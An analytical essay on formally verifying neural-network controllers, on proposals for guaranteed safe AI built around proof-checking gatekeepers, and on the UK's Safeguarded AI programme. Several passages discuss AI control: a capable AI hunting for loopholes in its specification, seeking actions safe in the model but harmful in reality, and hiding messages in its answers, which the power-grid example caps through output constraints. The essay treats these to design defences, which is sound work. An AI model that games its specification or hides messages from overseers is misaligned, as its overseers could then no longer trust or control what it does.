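The drone's network has three hidden layers of 64 neurons and must bring the drone to a target height within five seconds. CORA took 33 seconds to verify this, which is within the range that six tools needed in 2019 for a drone with a conventional controller, so the network was not a major obstacle here. But the result depends heavily on the tool. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces, and JuliaReach succeeded only after the starting set was shrunk to a hundredth of its width in each of six directions.

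The spacecraft has only four variables and simple dynamics. It must stay below a speed limit that falls as it approaches its target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear limit, but CORA's developers report that their computed set "explodes over time" although the simulated runs look stable. The benchmark also lets the spacecraft start just below the limit. At the closest permitted starting distance, it can start at up to 0.396 metres per second, and the limit there is 0.403.

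In the cart-pole problem, a moving cart balances a pole. CORA proved the requirement only after reducing the starting set to 40 per cent of its width in each of four dimensions, which leaves less than 3 per cent of its volume. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so an error can pass through the control loop 500 times, compared with 50 for the drone.

A closed-loop version of ACAS X shows how much a "verified" result can leave out. An aircraft is descending towards another about 130 feet below it, and the pilot gets advice from nine small networks, one at a time. The requirement covers every acceleration the pilot may choose, but the verification used a fixed rule that picks either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closest together. Under the second rule, CORA and CROWN-Reach verified only the slowest of four starting descents and found violations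 for the other three. However, the benchmark counts any vertical gap below 100 feet as a violation, even though the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from losing their horizontal separation.

The fourth tool, immrax, differed from the others in assuming that the network updates its command continuously, while the benchmarks have it update at fixed intervals. For one pendulum, the other three tools proved that the controller works, but immrax found that it fails. These results may both be correct, because immrax analyzed a different model of the system.

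The tools decided essentially the same problems in 2026 as in 2025, but JuliaReach became much faster on several of them. One double-pendulum proof took it 14 minutes, down from 40.

### Training a network to be verifiable

The two navigation controllers are the same size and have the same task, which is to steer a robot to a goal in six seconds without hitting an obstacle. The developers trained one in the usual way, on individual states. They trained the other on sets of states, adjusting its weights so that it gave good commands across each whole set.

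CORA verified the second controller about 180 times as fast as the first. The second was also easier for the other tools to verify, but CROWN-Reach was only six times as fast on it, using 25 pieces instead of 640. CORA's developers invented the training method, which may suit their tool especially well.

Training a controller to be robust doesn't guarantee that it meets the specification. In the double-pendulum benchmark, three tools found a violation by the controller labelled "more robust", while two of them proved the "less robust" one safe. The "more robust" controller had to meet stricter limits, so this doesn't show that the training made it worse.

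Training image classifiers to be verifiable has clearly reduced their accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. One classified 83.5 per cent of test images correctly, and for 66 per cent of test images α,β-CROWN also proved that no change of up to 2/255 in each pixel's brightness would alter the answer. When the developers trained the same design for changes of up to 8/255, accuracy fell to 57.2 per cent and the share with a proof fell to 35.5 per cent. Ordinary classifiers, which have no such guarantee, exceed 95 per cent accuracy on this dataset.

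### Networks outside a loop

VNN-COMP problems involve networks on their own, with no physical model and no error carried around a feedback loop. In the 2026 main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

These are some of α,β-CROWN's results:

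| Networks | Parameters | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with mostly two-valued weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45, all violations |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the VGG-16 problems let only one pixel change, which leaves most of the network's behaviour fixed. Transformers, the usual design for language models, are hard to verify, so the designers of the vision transformers made them tiny, with few, narrow layers. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the organisers of several benchmarks removed the problems that a simple method could solve.

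A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than any other tool. This is weak evidence that its answers were correct, because the benchmark's designers had already removed most cases with a known counterexample, so the benchmark would rarely expose a tool that wrongly answers "safe". ACT also received ten penalties for incorrect or unsupported answers on other benchmarks. The organisers eventually want to require every tool to supply a proof that another program can check.

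### What should a camera see?

An engineer can write the requirement for a network that controls a cart in terms of positions and speeds. But the requirement for a network that detects pedestrians would have to begin with "if a pedestrian is in this image", and nobody can express that as a condition on pixel values. Such a condition would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, so there would be little need for the network.

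Most image benchmarks use a substitute called local robustness. A person labels one photograph, and the tool proves that the network gives the same label to every image whose pixels differ from it by at most a small amount. The proof doesn't cover the next photograph, and it may not even cover the same scene from a slightly different position, because moving the camera can change many pixels by more than that. One benchmark does model camera movements, though only of around a hundredth of a millimetre, and α,β-CROWN solved 99 of its 100 problems.

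Another approach is to describe the images with a second network. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a controller steers a taxiing aircraft using a camera. The benchmark connects the controller to a generator that draws the camera's view from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two values that represent everything else in the scene. The combined network has only four inputs, and nine tools solved all 60 problems. These results cover every image the generator can produce, but we can only use data to find out whether a real camera ever produces others, for example with snow on the taxiway.

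DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme worked on physical systems with learned components, including perception. Its Assured Autonomy Tools Portal describes the aim as "continual assurance". This meant collecting evidence of safety during design and monitoring the system in use, instead of relying on one proof made in advance.

In one case study connected with the programme, researchers from Berkeley and Boeing tested an experimental network designed to keep a taxiing aircraft on a runway's centre line. They set a limit on how far the aircraft could stray from the line, rather than specifying what the network should see. They then used falsification, searching a flight simulator for conditions that made the aircraft break that limit, and varied factors such as the time of day and the clouds. In some runs the aircraft left the runway. Retraining the network on what they had learned removed several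 kinds of failure, but this method could not prove that none remained.

Stating the requirement for the whole vehicle is a sensible way around the missing specification, because distances are easy to define. The difficulty then is building a simulator that produces realistic images.

### What this means for large models

Nobody is close to verifying the weights of a large language model against a broad safety property. The largest models have around a trillion parameters, thousands of times as many as VGG-16, and their transformer design is difficult to verify. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that tools for large networks are usually incomplete, so they may fail to prove properties that are true.

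Memory is a more practical limit. Standard bound propagation must fit all of its matrices on one GPU, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. They adapted methods from the training of large models to spread the work over several GPUs. That should make it possible to verify larger networks, but it doesn't tighten the bounds or supply a specification.

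The perception problem also arises with language. One VNN-COMP benchmark concerns small filters that recognise, for example, when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers. The designers generated rewordings of a sentence, drew a box around the resulting points, and checked whether the filter gave the right answer everywhere in the box. It did in 418 cases and failed somewhere in the box in the other 662. Even a successful proof covers only the filter, which has about 4,000 parameters, and not the language model. A new rewording could fall outside the box, and a point inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

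These limits matter most for plans that require a proof about the model's own weights. Plans that check each output instead can treat the model as a black box, as a Simplex monitor does, so the proof doesn't depend on the model's size.

Checking outputs works best when the output contains everything the checker needs, as a mathematical proof does. A monitor that checks whether a car may accelerate also needs the distance to the pedestrian. If a neural network estimates that distance from a camera image, the monitor still depends on the network's perception being correct.

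## What do proposals for guaranteed safe AI assume, and how does the record bear on them?

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for checking what an AI system does against a formal definition of safety. A gatekeeper would let an action take effect only if it came with a valid proof that the action was safe. Most of the proposals do not require a proof about the AI's weights, but someone would still have to model the world in which the AI acts and define harm in terms of that model, and engineers struggled to do either for trucks and engines.

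### The framework

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general framework. The group includes prominent AI researchers, such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and several people who know the history of verification first-hand. Sanjit Seshia worked with Toyota on extracting requirements from simulations, Alessandro Abate helps organise ARCH-COMP, and Clark Barrett helped develop Reluplex.

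They define a guaranteed safe system as one whose guarantee comes from three components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world. It should cover every future effect that matters for safety, and over-approximate those effects where possible.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, using the terms of the world model.
- The verifier produces the guarantee. This can be a proof that the AI always meets the specification in the model, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

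A specification needs a world model to restrict what the AI's outputs lead to, because without one it could restrict only the outputs themselves, for example by banning certain words.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. These are some of the levels:

| Component | Level 0 | A middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
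| Specification | None | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything that people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | 4: an automated search for inputs that cause failures | 10: a sound limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Under proposals for guaranteed safe AI, strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Falsification, which Toyota's engineers favoured, is at about level 4, while a sound reachability computation or a checked barrier certificate would be at level 9. This requirement is therefore stricter than most of what industry adopted for physical systems.

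The framework also draws on earlier work by Seshia and colleagues, who proposed 15 principles for verified AI. One is to state the requirement for the whole system when nobody can state it for a component, as in the study of the taxiing aircraft. Another is to split a proof among components, even if some have no specification, by automatically inferring what each must guarantee to the others. They also recommend connecting proofs made during design with monitoring while the system runs.

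### Proof as the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had already argued for stronger guarantees in *Provably safe systems*. They want critical machines to be physically unable to act without a proof. A graphics processor would run only programs that carried a proof of compliance with its rules, and a drone would not fly without one. AI could write the programs and their proofs, but not the proof checker. One existing checker has only about 300 lines of Python, so people could inspect it thoroughly.

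They also expect that most powerful systems in use would not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Instead, AI would work out what a trained network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. This is much more ambitious than a gatekeeper, and it would not supply a missing specification. For example, rewriting a pedestrian detector as readable code would not provide a definition of a pedestrian to verify the code against.

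Omohundro has since emphasised gatekeepers. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), his co-author Ammann's defence of the framework, he agreed that direct verification of transformers is unlikely to be practical.

Tegmark and Omohundro call proof "the only path" to controllable AI. Their argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, according to which any statement that is true in every structure satisfying a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They conclude from this, and from the fact that computers have finitely many states, that a safety property with no proof can be violated, and that a powerful enough AI may find a way to violate it.

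The argument works only in principle for a finite computer. Checking every state would always prove a safe computer safe, but even a small one has far too many states to check. The argument is weaker for physical systems. If the axioms for a thermostat do not mention how powerful the heater is, nobody can prove that the room stays above 15 degrees. The lack of a proof shows only that some room consistent with the axioms would get colder, and the real one may not. For hybrid automata in general, the undecidability result in the first section implies that, whatever axioms one chooses, some safe automata cannot be proved safe.

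Omohundro's comment on Ammann's post makes a more modest claim, that a complex system without a proof is "very likely to be unsafe". This is plausible for software under attack by a capable adversary but less convincing for machines that nobody is attacking. Waymo's cars have no such proof, yet have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

### The argument from the record

The history of hybrid systems suggests a simple argument against expecting these guarantees soon:

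1. A guarantee needs a faithful model, a specification that a computer can check, a proof that someone can find, and organisations willing to use it.
2. Each of these was an obstacle for much simpler systems, such as a throttle or a truck's steering software.
3. The open world, with people in it, is harder to model than a throttle.
4. Guarantees for AI systems that act in the open world are therefore unlikely soon.

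Such doubts predate the proposals. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that provably safe general AI was feasible and noted that a revision of physics could make a proof irrelevant. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current physics is accurate enough for the conditions in which AI systems operate. They are probably right, but the obstacle for engineers was inaccurate models of particular systems, not unknown laws of physics. A car can hit a wall on a wet road because the friction in the model was wrong, even though the car obeys the known laws.

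### How accurate does the model have to be?

Dickson (2024) writes in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that "mathematical proofs work on symbol systems not on the world." One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the landing software would not cause it to fail. By one estimate, even perfect software would remove only about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

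Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* applies the same objection to the framework: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds maintains a widely used software-testing library and attended the workshop where the framework paper was drafted, so the objection comes from someone familiar with the work.

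Ammann replies that a model has to be correct but need not be exact. Such over-approximation has worked for physical motion, for example in the self-driving software tested on Munich traffic. But a conservative model can be too loose to prove a property that is true, as in the thermostat example in the first section.

The two sides disagree most clearly about DNA synthesis. Dickson argues that predicting exactly what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the whole body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. The starting data would also be a problem. Researchers at Google mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, a millionth of the whole, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of the whole brain would take up about 1.4 million petabytes.

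Ammann thinks a much smaller model would be enough. To show that a virus cannot infect people, one could check whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, which means modelling only a tiny patch of the cell's surface. Ammann accepts that this test is beyond current capabilities. It would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, and it would miss sequences that cause harm in other ways, such as by producing a toxin, a harm that Dalrymple and colleagues include in their example specification for DNA synthesis.

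In Omohundro's version, a safety board would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would refuse to make anything else. This looks far more achievable because the proof would need no model of biology and would concern the machine's software and its protection against tampering. The seL4 team completed a proof of roughly this kind for software. But the guarantee would be only as good as the board's judgement about biology.

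Defenders also say critics demand too much certainty. Martinez Suñe, replying to Dickson, wrote that the approach needs a measurable limit on the probability of failure, not a failure rate of zero. Dickson is much less interested in a 1 per cent limit on the chance that a DNA machine makes a dangerous pathogen than in a guarantee that it never will. A limit of one in a billion would be very interesting, but would need an equally reliable model.

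Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how errors in the model weaken a safety proof. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, an AI proved safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in a million, that bound is 99.9 per cent for 1,000 steps but only 37 per cent for a million. A controller that acts ten times a second takes a million steps in about 28 hours.

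The true risk may be much lower, because model errors do not always cause harm. But for this formula alone to show that the same controller meets aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours, the model could be wrong at most once in about 36 trillion steps, a rate nobody could confirm by testing.

The usual remedy is to rely on the model only briefly and watch for signs that it is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a backup when they disagree. Hatfield-Dodds, in a comment on Ammann's post, likes such monitoring but thinks it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That seems too harsh, because a proof that assumes a dry road is still a proof, and it makes sense to check whether the road is dry. The monitor's weakness is that some errors show up only after the damage is done.

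Dalrymple and colleagues have two more general replies. One is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model only makes them explicit. This is an advantage, since regulators can question a written assumption. But a test on real roads does not need a model of how pedestrians behave, because it includes actual pedestrians. Waymo's figures rest on the assumption that future driving will resemble past driving, which is easier to examine than thousands of equations.

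Their other reply is that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, accurate world models must be possible. That is true of some kind of model, but an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the gatekeeper might let through. The attacker's model can also be a black box that nobody else understands.

### Who could write the specification?

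Requirements get harder to write when they concern everything a program might affect. A commenter on Dickson's post imagined a program that sends ordinary requests to a database server on the internet and happens to trigger an unknown bug. To rule this out, a specification would have to describe every way other people's systems can fail. Specifying that a program must resist attacks is much easier, because that requirement concerns only the program itself.

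When a concept such as harm is too vague to formalise, engineers can use a substitute that is easier to measure. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a substitute which works in normal conditions may fail once a capable AI optimises for it. In a mild form of this problem, some of the advice that ACAS X's designers had optimised led towards near collisions. Scania's vague requirements were a nuisance, but a powerful AI might also search for loopholes in its requirements, which Scania's steering software did not do.

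Ammann replies that a specification only has to define which states the system must avoid in one particular setting, not everything people value, and that AI tools can help by finding cases the specification's writers did not expect. That would help with contradictory or incomplete requirements, but not much when people disagree about what counts as harm.

The most convincing examples in these proposals are short requirements about machines. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in an approved place or stop after a set time. These resemble properties that industry has already proved, such as the absence of run-time errors in the A340's flight-control software. They would be valuable even if the rest of the programme failed. The limits on chips would still depend on trustworthy hardware, though, and attackers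 have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the chips they ran on.

### Is checking a proof enough?

A proof can be very hard to find and still easy to check. Tegmark and Omohundro build much of their case on this, because it means people could use proofs from an AI they do not trust. KeYmaera X already checks the invariants that Pegasus suggests, so its proofs do not depend on Pegasus being correct.

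Checking a proof takes little computation only if the proof is reasonably short. KeYmaera X's partial proof for the coupled oscillators took 54 million steps, and some proofs may be far longer. Verifying ReLU networks is so hard in the worst case that most computer scientists would expect some true safety properties to have no short proof for even a more capable AI to find.

Designers can avoid many of these cases by building systems that are easy to verify, as Omohundro argued in reply to Dickson. The software of Paris Métro Line 14, for example, was designed from the start to be proved correct. Splitting a problem also helps. Tegmark and Omohundro note that searching for two separate proofs of length n takes on the order of 2^n + 2^n attempts, instead of 2^(2n) for a single proof of length 2n. With n = 20, that is about 2 million attempts instead of a trillion. But the pieces have to be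 independent enough to prove separately, and the parts of a physical machine often are not.

Defenders also argue that formal methods spread slowly because they needed scarce specialists. Ammann says past successes such as seL4 were highly labour-intensive and expects AI to change that. The industrial surveys partly support this argument, since engineers complained more often about a lack of knowledge than about the size of the systems. Critics mostly accept the argument too. Dickson agrees that AI is likely to help with proofs but sees much less evidence that it will help with modelling and specification, where the greatest difficulties arise. This distinction matters more now than it did in 2024, because AI has since become very good at proving theorems.

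### Would anyone use it?

Formal verification lost out at Scania partly because the company had already paid for testing. Dalrymple and colleagues expect their methods to become cheaper with use. Once researchers have good specifications and efficient verifiers, developers could check each new AI system at little extra cost, whereas they have to repeat expensive tests for each one.

This is most plausible for a gatekeeper, whose proof would stay valid when a company replaced the AI, as with Simplex. But each new use would need its own world model and specification. Ammann expects many narrow applications instead of one general one, so much of the work would have to be repeated for every new power grid or factory.

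Hatfield-Dodds doubts that verified software can compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If so, adopting verification voluntarily would put careful companies at a disadvantage. Tegmark and Omohundro would make verification compulsory by requiring all makers of powerful hardware to build in the proof check. They compare this to drug regulation, where companies invest in clinical trials because they cannot sell a drug without them. Rockwell Collins responded to a similar requirement on a small scale when it paid for its most expensive proof to obtain a US security certificate. A worldwide rule for chips would need far more political agreement than that.

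Proofs could also help rivals trust one another. A government might accept a proof that another country's data centre had stayed within an agreed limit, without seeing what the centre was computing. Dickson asks how anyone would know that the proof describes the machine actually in the building. Someone would have to inspect the hardware, and companies might refuse. Ammann suggests tying the proof to the system cryptographically, but agrees that people would still need to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

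Dickson also argues that proofs about machines in the physical world would be worth so much money that, if they were remotely practical, several examples would come to mind. Ammann cites passenger aviation and railways as existing applications, and a commenter on Dickson's post named ACAS X as evidence that the technology is mature. These examples do not fully answer the objection, because the completed proofs in aircraft and metros were mostly about software, and the ACAS X study did not prove the whole system safe.

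Hatfield-Dodds went further in the discussion under Ammann's post and called the proposals "vaporware". Another commenter thought this was unfair because the framework was less than a year old and funded projects were about to test it. The UK's Safeguarded AI programme was the largest of these projects.

### Is a gatekeeper like the methods that worked?

The record counts most strongly against attempts to prove a whole system safe. A gatekeeper is closer to runtime assurance, which engineers have used successfully on fighter jets and airliners. Ammann makes this connection, citing the black-box version of Simplex. Like a Simplex monitor, the gatekeeper would only have to check that the system can still recover after the next step or two.

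This weakens the argument considerably, because the gatekeeper's own model is then the one whose size matters, and it may be small. But runtime assurance had some advantages that a gatekeeper for a powerful AI may lack.

A fighter jet's backup can be to roll level and pull up, and a car's can be to brake. The backup for an AI that designs drugs could be to do nothing, since that leaves nobody worse off than before. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that doing nothing would not work for the controller of a moving car, which needs a trustworthy replacement. A backup is even harder to find for an action that cannot be undone, such as publishing a document, so the gatekeeper's decision would have to be right the first time.

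Auto GCAS also guards against only one danger, hitting the ground, and has a map of the terrain, whereas a gatekeeper needs a model of every kind of harm it is supposed to prevent. Pilots are not trying to fool Auto GCAS, but a gatekeeper may face an AI that is looking for actions that are safe in the model and harmful in reality.

The successes of runtime assurance also provide only limited evidence that safety can be proved. Auto GCAS earned its reputation through test flights and by saving pilots. Its record supports the idea that a simple safeguard can make a complicated system safer, but does not show that anyone can guarantee the system's safety.

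Ammann also limits the approach to AI systems that are too dangerous to interact with directly but not capable enough to discover and exploit new physics. In Ammann's account, it suits well-understood fields that chaotic behaviour does not dominate. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates describe closed, well-understood settings when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but current or near-future AI in general when they argue that guarantees are necessary.

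The complaint is justified for some of the published examples. Dalrymple and colleagues include translating code from one language to another, which is well defined, but also household robots that never harm anyone and an AI that stabilises the climate without damaging ecosystems. Success in translating code would be very little evidence that the climate task is feasible.

### A bounded case: running a power grid

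Ammann names electrical grids as a good use for these methods. Suppose an AI decides every five minutes how much power each plant should supply to a town that will need between 90 and 100 megawatts. Two identical lines connect the town to a cheap, distant plant, and each can carry 60 megawatts. A more expensive local plant can supply up to 60 megawatts and adjusts its output to meet the remaining demand.

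The world model consists of these limits, the range of demand and the fact that the two lines share the load equally. The specification is that the town gets enough power and no line carries more than 60 megawatts, even if the other line fails. The verifier only has to check a few inequalities:

| AI's proposal for the distant plant | Local plant supplies | Load on one line if the other fails | Gatekeeper's decision |
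|---|---|---|---|
| 70 MW | 20 to 30 MW | 70 MW | Reject |
| 55 MW | 35 to 45 MW | 55 MW | Accept |
| 35 MW | 55 to 65 MW | 35 MW | Reject, because the local plant cannot supply 65 MW |

In the framework's terms, this is an audited world model at level 3, a hand-written specification at level 3 and a verifier at level 9. If the AI's proposal fails, the gatekeeper can use a standard schedule that engineers have already checked, such as 50 megawatts from the distant plant.

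The example also shows how a gatekeeper could limit hidden messages in the AI's answers. Any output from 40 to 60 megawatts passes the check. If the AI can choose in steps of 0.1 megawatts, it has 201 acceptable answers, so each choice could carry almost 8 bits of information, enough for a letter of text. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. Here, the gatekeeper could require the cheapest acceptable schedule, which is exactly 60 megawatts. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, so its response could carry at most one bit.

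The specification still does not cover a failure of the distant plant, which would leave the local plant unable to supply the town alone. Demand may also leave the predicted range. If it did so in one interval out of 10,000, the proof would not apply to about ten intervals a year.

The model also leaves out the much harder problem of what happens in the first seconds after a line fails, when voltages and frequencies swing. CORA's proof that the 14-bus test network recovers from one brief fault took 299 seconds, almost all of a five-minute interval. Engineers could do some of this work in advance for a range of schedules, but a wider range makes the computation harder. They would probably have to prove the simple limits and rely on safety margins and simulation for the rest.

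### An open-ended case: advising a person

If someone asks an AI system whether to stop taking a prescribed sleeping pill, the world model has to cover the person's body and, harder still, what the person will do after reading the answer.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling human behaviour as a set of possible reactions and requiring safety for every one. This works for a pedestrian, whose speed has a physical limit, but no such limit applies to how someone may react to a sentence. If the model allows every reaction, the gatekeeper would have to reject every answer, even "ask your doctor", since the reader might misunderstand it or do the opposite, with harmful results. If the model leaves some reactions out, someone has to justify leaving them out. A commenter asked Ammann how anyone could produce "a sound overapproximation of human psychology", and there is no obvious answer.

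The specification is no easier to write, because stopping the pill may harm one person, continuing it may harm another, and people may disagree about which outcome is worse. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that the AI never give advice it believes to be harmful, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to read the AI's beliefs.

That leaves the verifier with nothing definite to prove. A second AI could judge whether each answer seems harmful, which would be a level 2 specification. This could prevent many bad answers, but nobody could prove that the judge was right. There is also no safe default, because a person who gets no answer may stop taking the pill anyway.

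Ammann agrees that the approach is not promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. Developers could narrow the task by having the AI fill in a form with a drug and a dose, which a gatekeeper would check against a table of approved limits. They could then prove that the system never recommends more than the maximum dose, but not that the person should be taking the drug.

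## What happened when the UK's Safeguarded AI programme tried cyber-physical systems?

In 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, set out to show that AI could help run power grids and other critical systems under mathematical safety guarantees. Nine teams prepared models and test problems. ARIA then cancelled the phase in which some teams would have built working systems and moved its applications funding to cybersecurity, so the programme never established whether such guarantees were feasible for physical systems.

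### The plan in 2024

David Dalrymple, who led the writing of the guaranteed safe AI framework, designed the programme and became its first director. The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024) reported its launch in April. ARIA committed £59 million over four years. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) illustrates the stakes with the power grid. Balancing supply and demand on Britain's grid cost £7 billion in 2022–23, so even a small improvement could save a lot of money.

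Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding thesis, planned three areas of work, each meant to answer an objection:

- A toolkit for writing models, specifications and proofs would answer the claim that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world.
- Machine-learning research would answer the claim that AI with a safety proof could not compete with ordinary AI. Its goal was a controller that had a proof and also performed better than controllers without one.
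- Applications would answer the claim that nobody would use such systems, by getting an organisation to adopt one.

A typical specification would limit the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unhurt if the controller had done nothing. Dalrymple also wanted a backup controller to take over whenever the main one failed its safety check, as in the Simplex architecture.

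The demonstration also had a political purpose. Dalrymple argued that rival countries and companies could rationally agree to use the most powerful AI only inside systems with safety guarantees. He thought this would require the guarantees to be less than 15 years away and the restricted AI to deliver more than 5 per cent of the value of unrestricted AI. He put the prevailing estimates at 30 years and 3 per cent, and hoped a successful programme would change them to 13 years and 6 per cent.

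Dalrymple chose problems that avoided some of the worst modelling difficulties. The science had to be settled, the system could not be chaotic, and engineers had to already have a method to compare the AI with. Ideally, a problem would be hard only because "there's just a lot of moving parts".

### What the nine teams did

In August 2024 ARIA offered £5.4 million for about ten teams to work on applications until March 2026. The call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), required these teams to find out what customers needed, collect data, draft models and specifications by hand, and write test problems of increasing difficulty for the rest of the programme to use. It did not require them to prove anything. In a second phase, two to four full-time teams would share about £8.4 million to build a proof of concept with the programme's new tools, and then a product. ARIA hoped an operator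 would be using such a product by 2028.

The call left out verified software because ARIA's mission was to change what people thought possible, and ARIA considered software proofs "already perceived to be possible and valuable by the AI community".

The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* describes two of the nine projects. One, SAGEflex, was about coordinating millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on Britain's grid. If a million cars that each charge at 7 kilowatts postpone charging when power is short, demand falls by 7 gigawatts, the output of several large power stations, but it jumps back by as much if they all resume at once. The researchers wanted to use multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many AI controllers learn by trial and error to work together. They said grid operators had not adopted this method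 because it lacked safety guarantees. They planned to write safety specifications, a series of test problems and a software platform for comparing controllers.

The other Oxford project was about AI that manages business processes. The plan was to build probabilistic models of these processes and analyse them with PRISM, an established verification tool. A third team, from the clinical-trials company Lindus Health (2025), worked with Oxford researchers on AI for designing trials.

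The most detailed published results come from SAILS, a project on pharmaceutical supply chains led by the start-up HASH. According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, the team interviewed more than 80 people who work in these supply chains, built a library and mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and identified the most promising uses for AI with guarantees. This is useful groundwork, but it does not include a proof that any supply chain is safe.

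### Two cancellations

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning research first. It had planned to award an £18 million grant to one organisation, with applications due by 1 October 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November, Dalrymple said it stopped because every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he thought general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the skills the grant was supposed to develop. When he told colleagues that ARIA would probably reject every applicant, its chief technology officer suggested stopping the selection immediately.

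ARIA then cancelled the second phase of cyber-physical applications. It let the existing projects run to their scheduled end and considered extending a few that had made exceptional progress.

ARIA gave a different reason for this decision. It had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way to provide powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. That plan relied on companies not making AI with dangerous uses openly available, and ARIA concluded that they had already made it available. It now thought it could achieve more in cybersecurity, where the need was more urgent.

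Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became its technical adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, a new thesis published in May 2026, Ammann wrote that international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely to arrive in time. The programme would focus on making society more resilient instead.

The table shows how the main parts of the programme changed. The sums are what ARIA offered applicants, so they may differ from what it spent. The figure for the toolkit's software comes from Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025).

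| Part of the programme | Money offered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Theory for the toolkit | £3.5m | 22 projects, 15 of them still active in August 2026 |
| Software and interfaces for the toolkit | £14.2m | Continued with a wider scope |
| Machine learning | £18m | Cancelled, with the money moved to the toolkit |
| Cyber-physical applications, first phase | £5.4m | Nine teams, allowed to finish |
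| Cyber-physical applications, second phase | £8.4m | Cancelled |
| Cybersecurity applications | £20m | Eight projects with £22m |

### Why ARIA chose cybersecurity

ARIA's cybersecurity call, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), makes the case for focusing on code. An attack over a network works by making code do something its designers did not intend. If a specification covers everything the code may do, and a proof shows that the code does nothing else, the attacker has nothing left to exploit. Engineers can therefore, in principle, describe the whole problem, which they cannot do for a city's traffic.

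ARIA bounds the problem partly by excluding badly configured systems, tampering by suppliers, attacks that trick people, and secrets that leak through a chip's physical behaviour. By the estimates ARIA cites, the remaining attacks account for only 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks worldwide. ARIA also warns that a specification may be incomplete, so it wanted an independent team to attack everything the others had verified.

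The projects run in eight-week cycles. A team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, the attackers spend a week trying to break it, and the team uses the last week to review the results and choose its next target. Dalrymple had said he preferred information technology partly because it offered fast feedback. He also wanted results sooner because he expected AI to change society sooner.

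His first idea for a target was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which once communicated over dedicated wires but now use the internet. The firewall would protect this infrastructure without anyone having to model how it behaves. HACMS had protected a helicopter's flight software in the same way, and Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, was about to become ARIA's chief executive.

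By December 2026, eight projects were testing whether AI could help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use, from systems that contain AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. ARIA had scheduled the first projects to start in September, so it is too early to judge them. But the choice of code looks reasonable, since Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported in October that the company's AI model Claude had proved security properties of 123 software libraries.

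### What the toolkit still offers for hybrid systems

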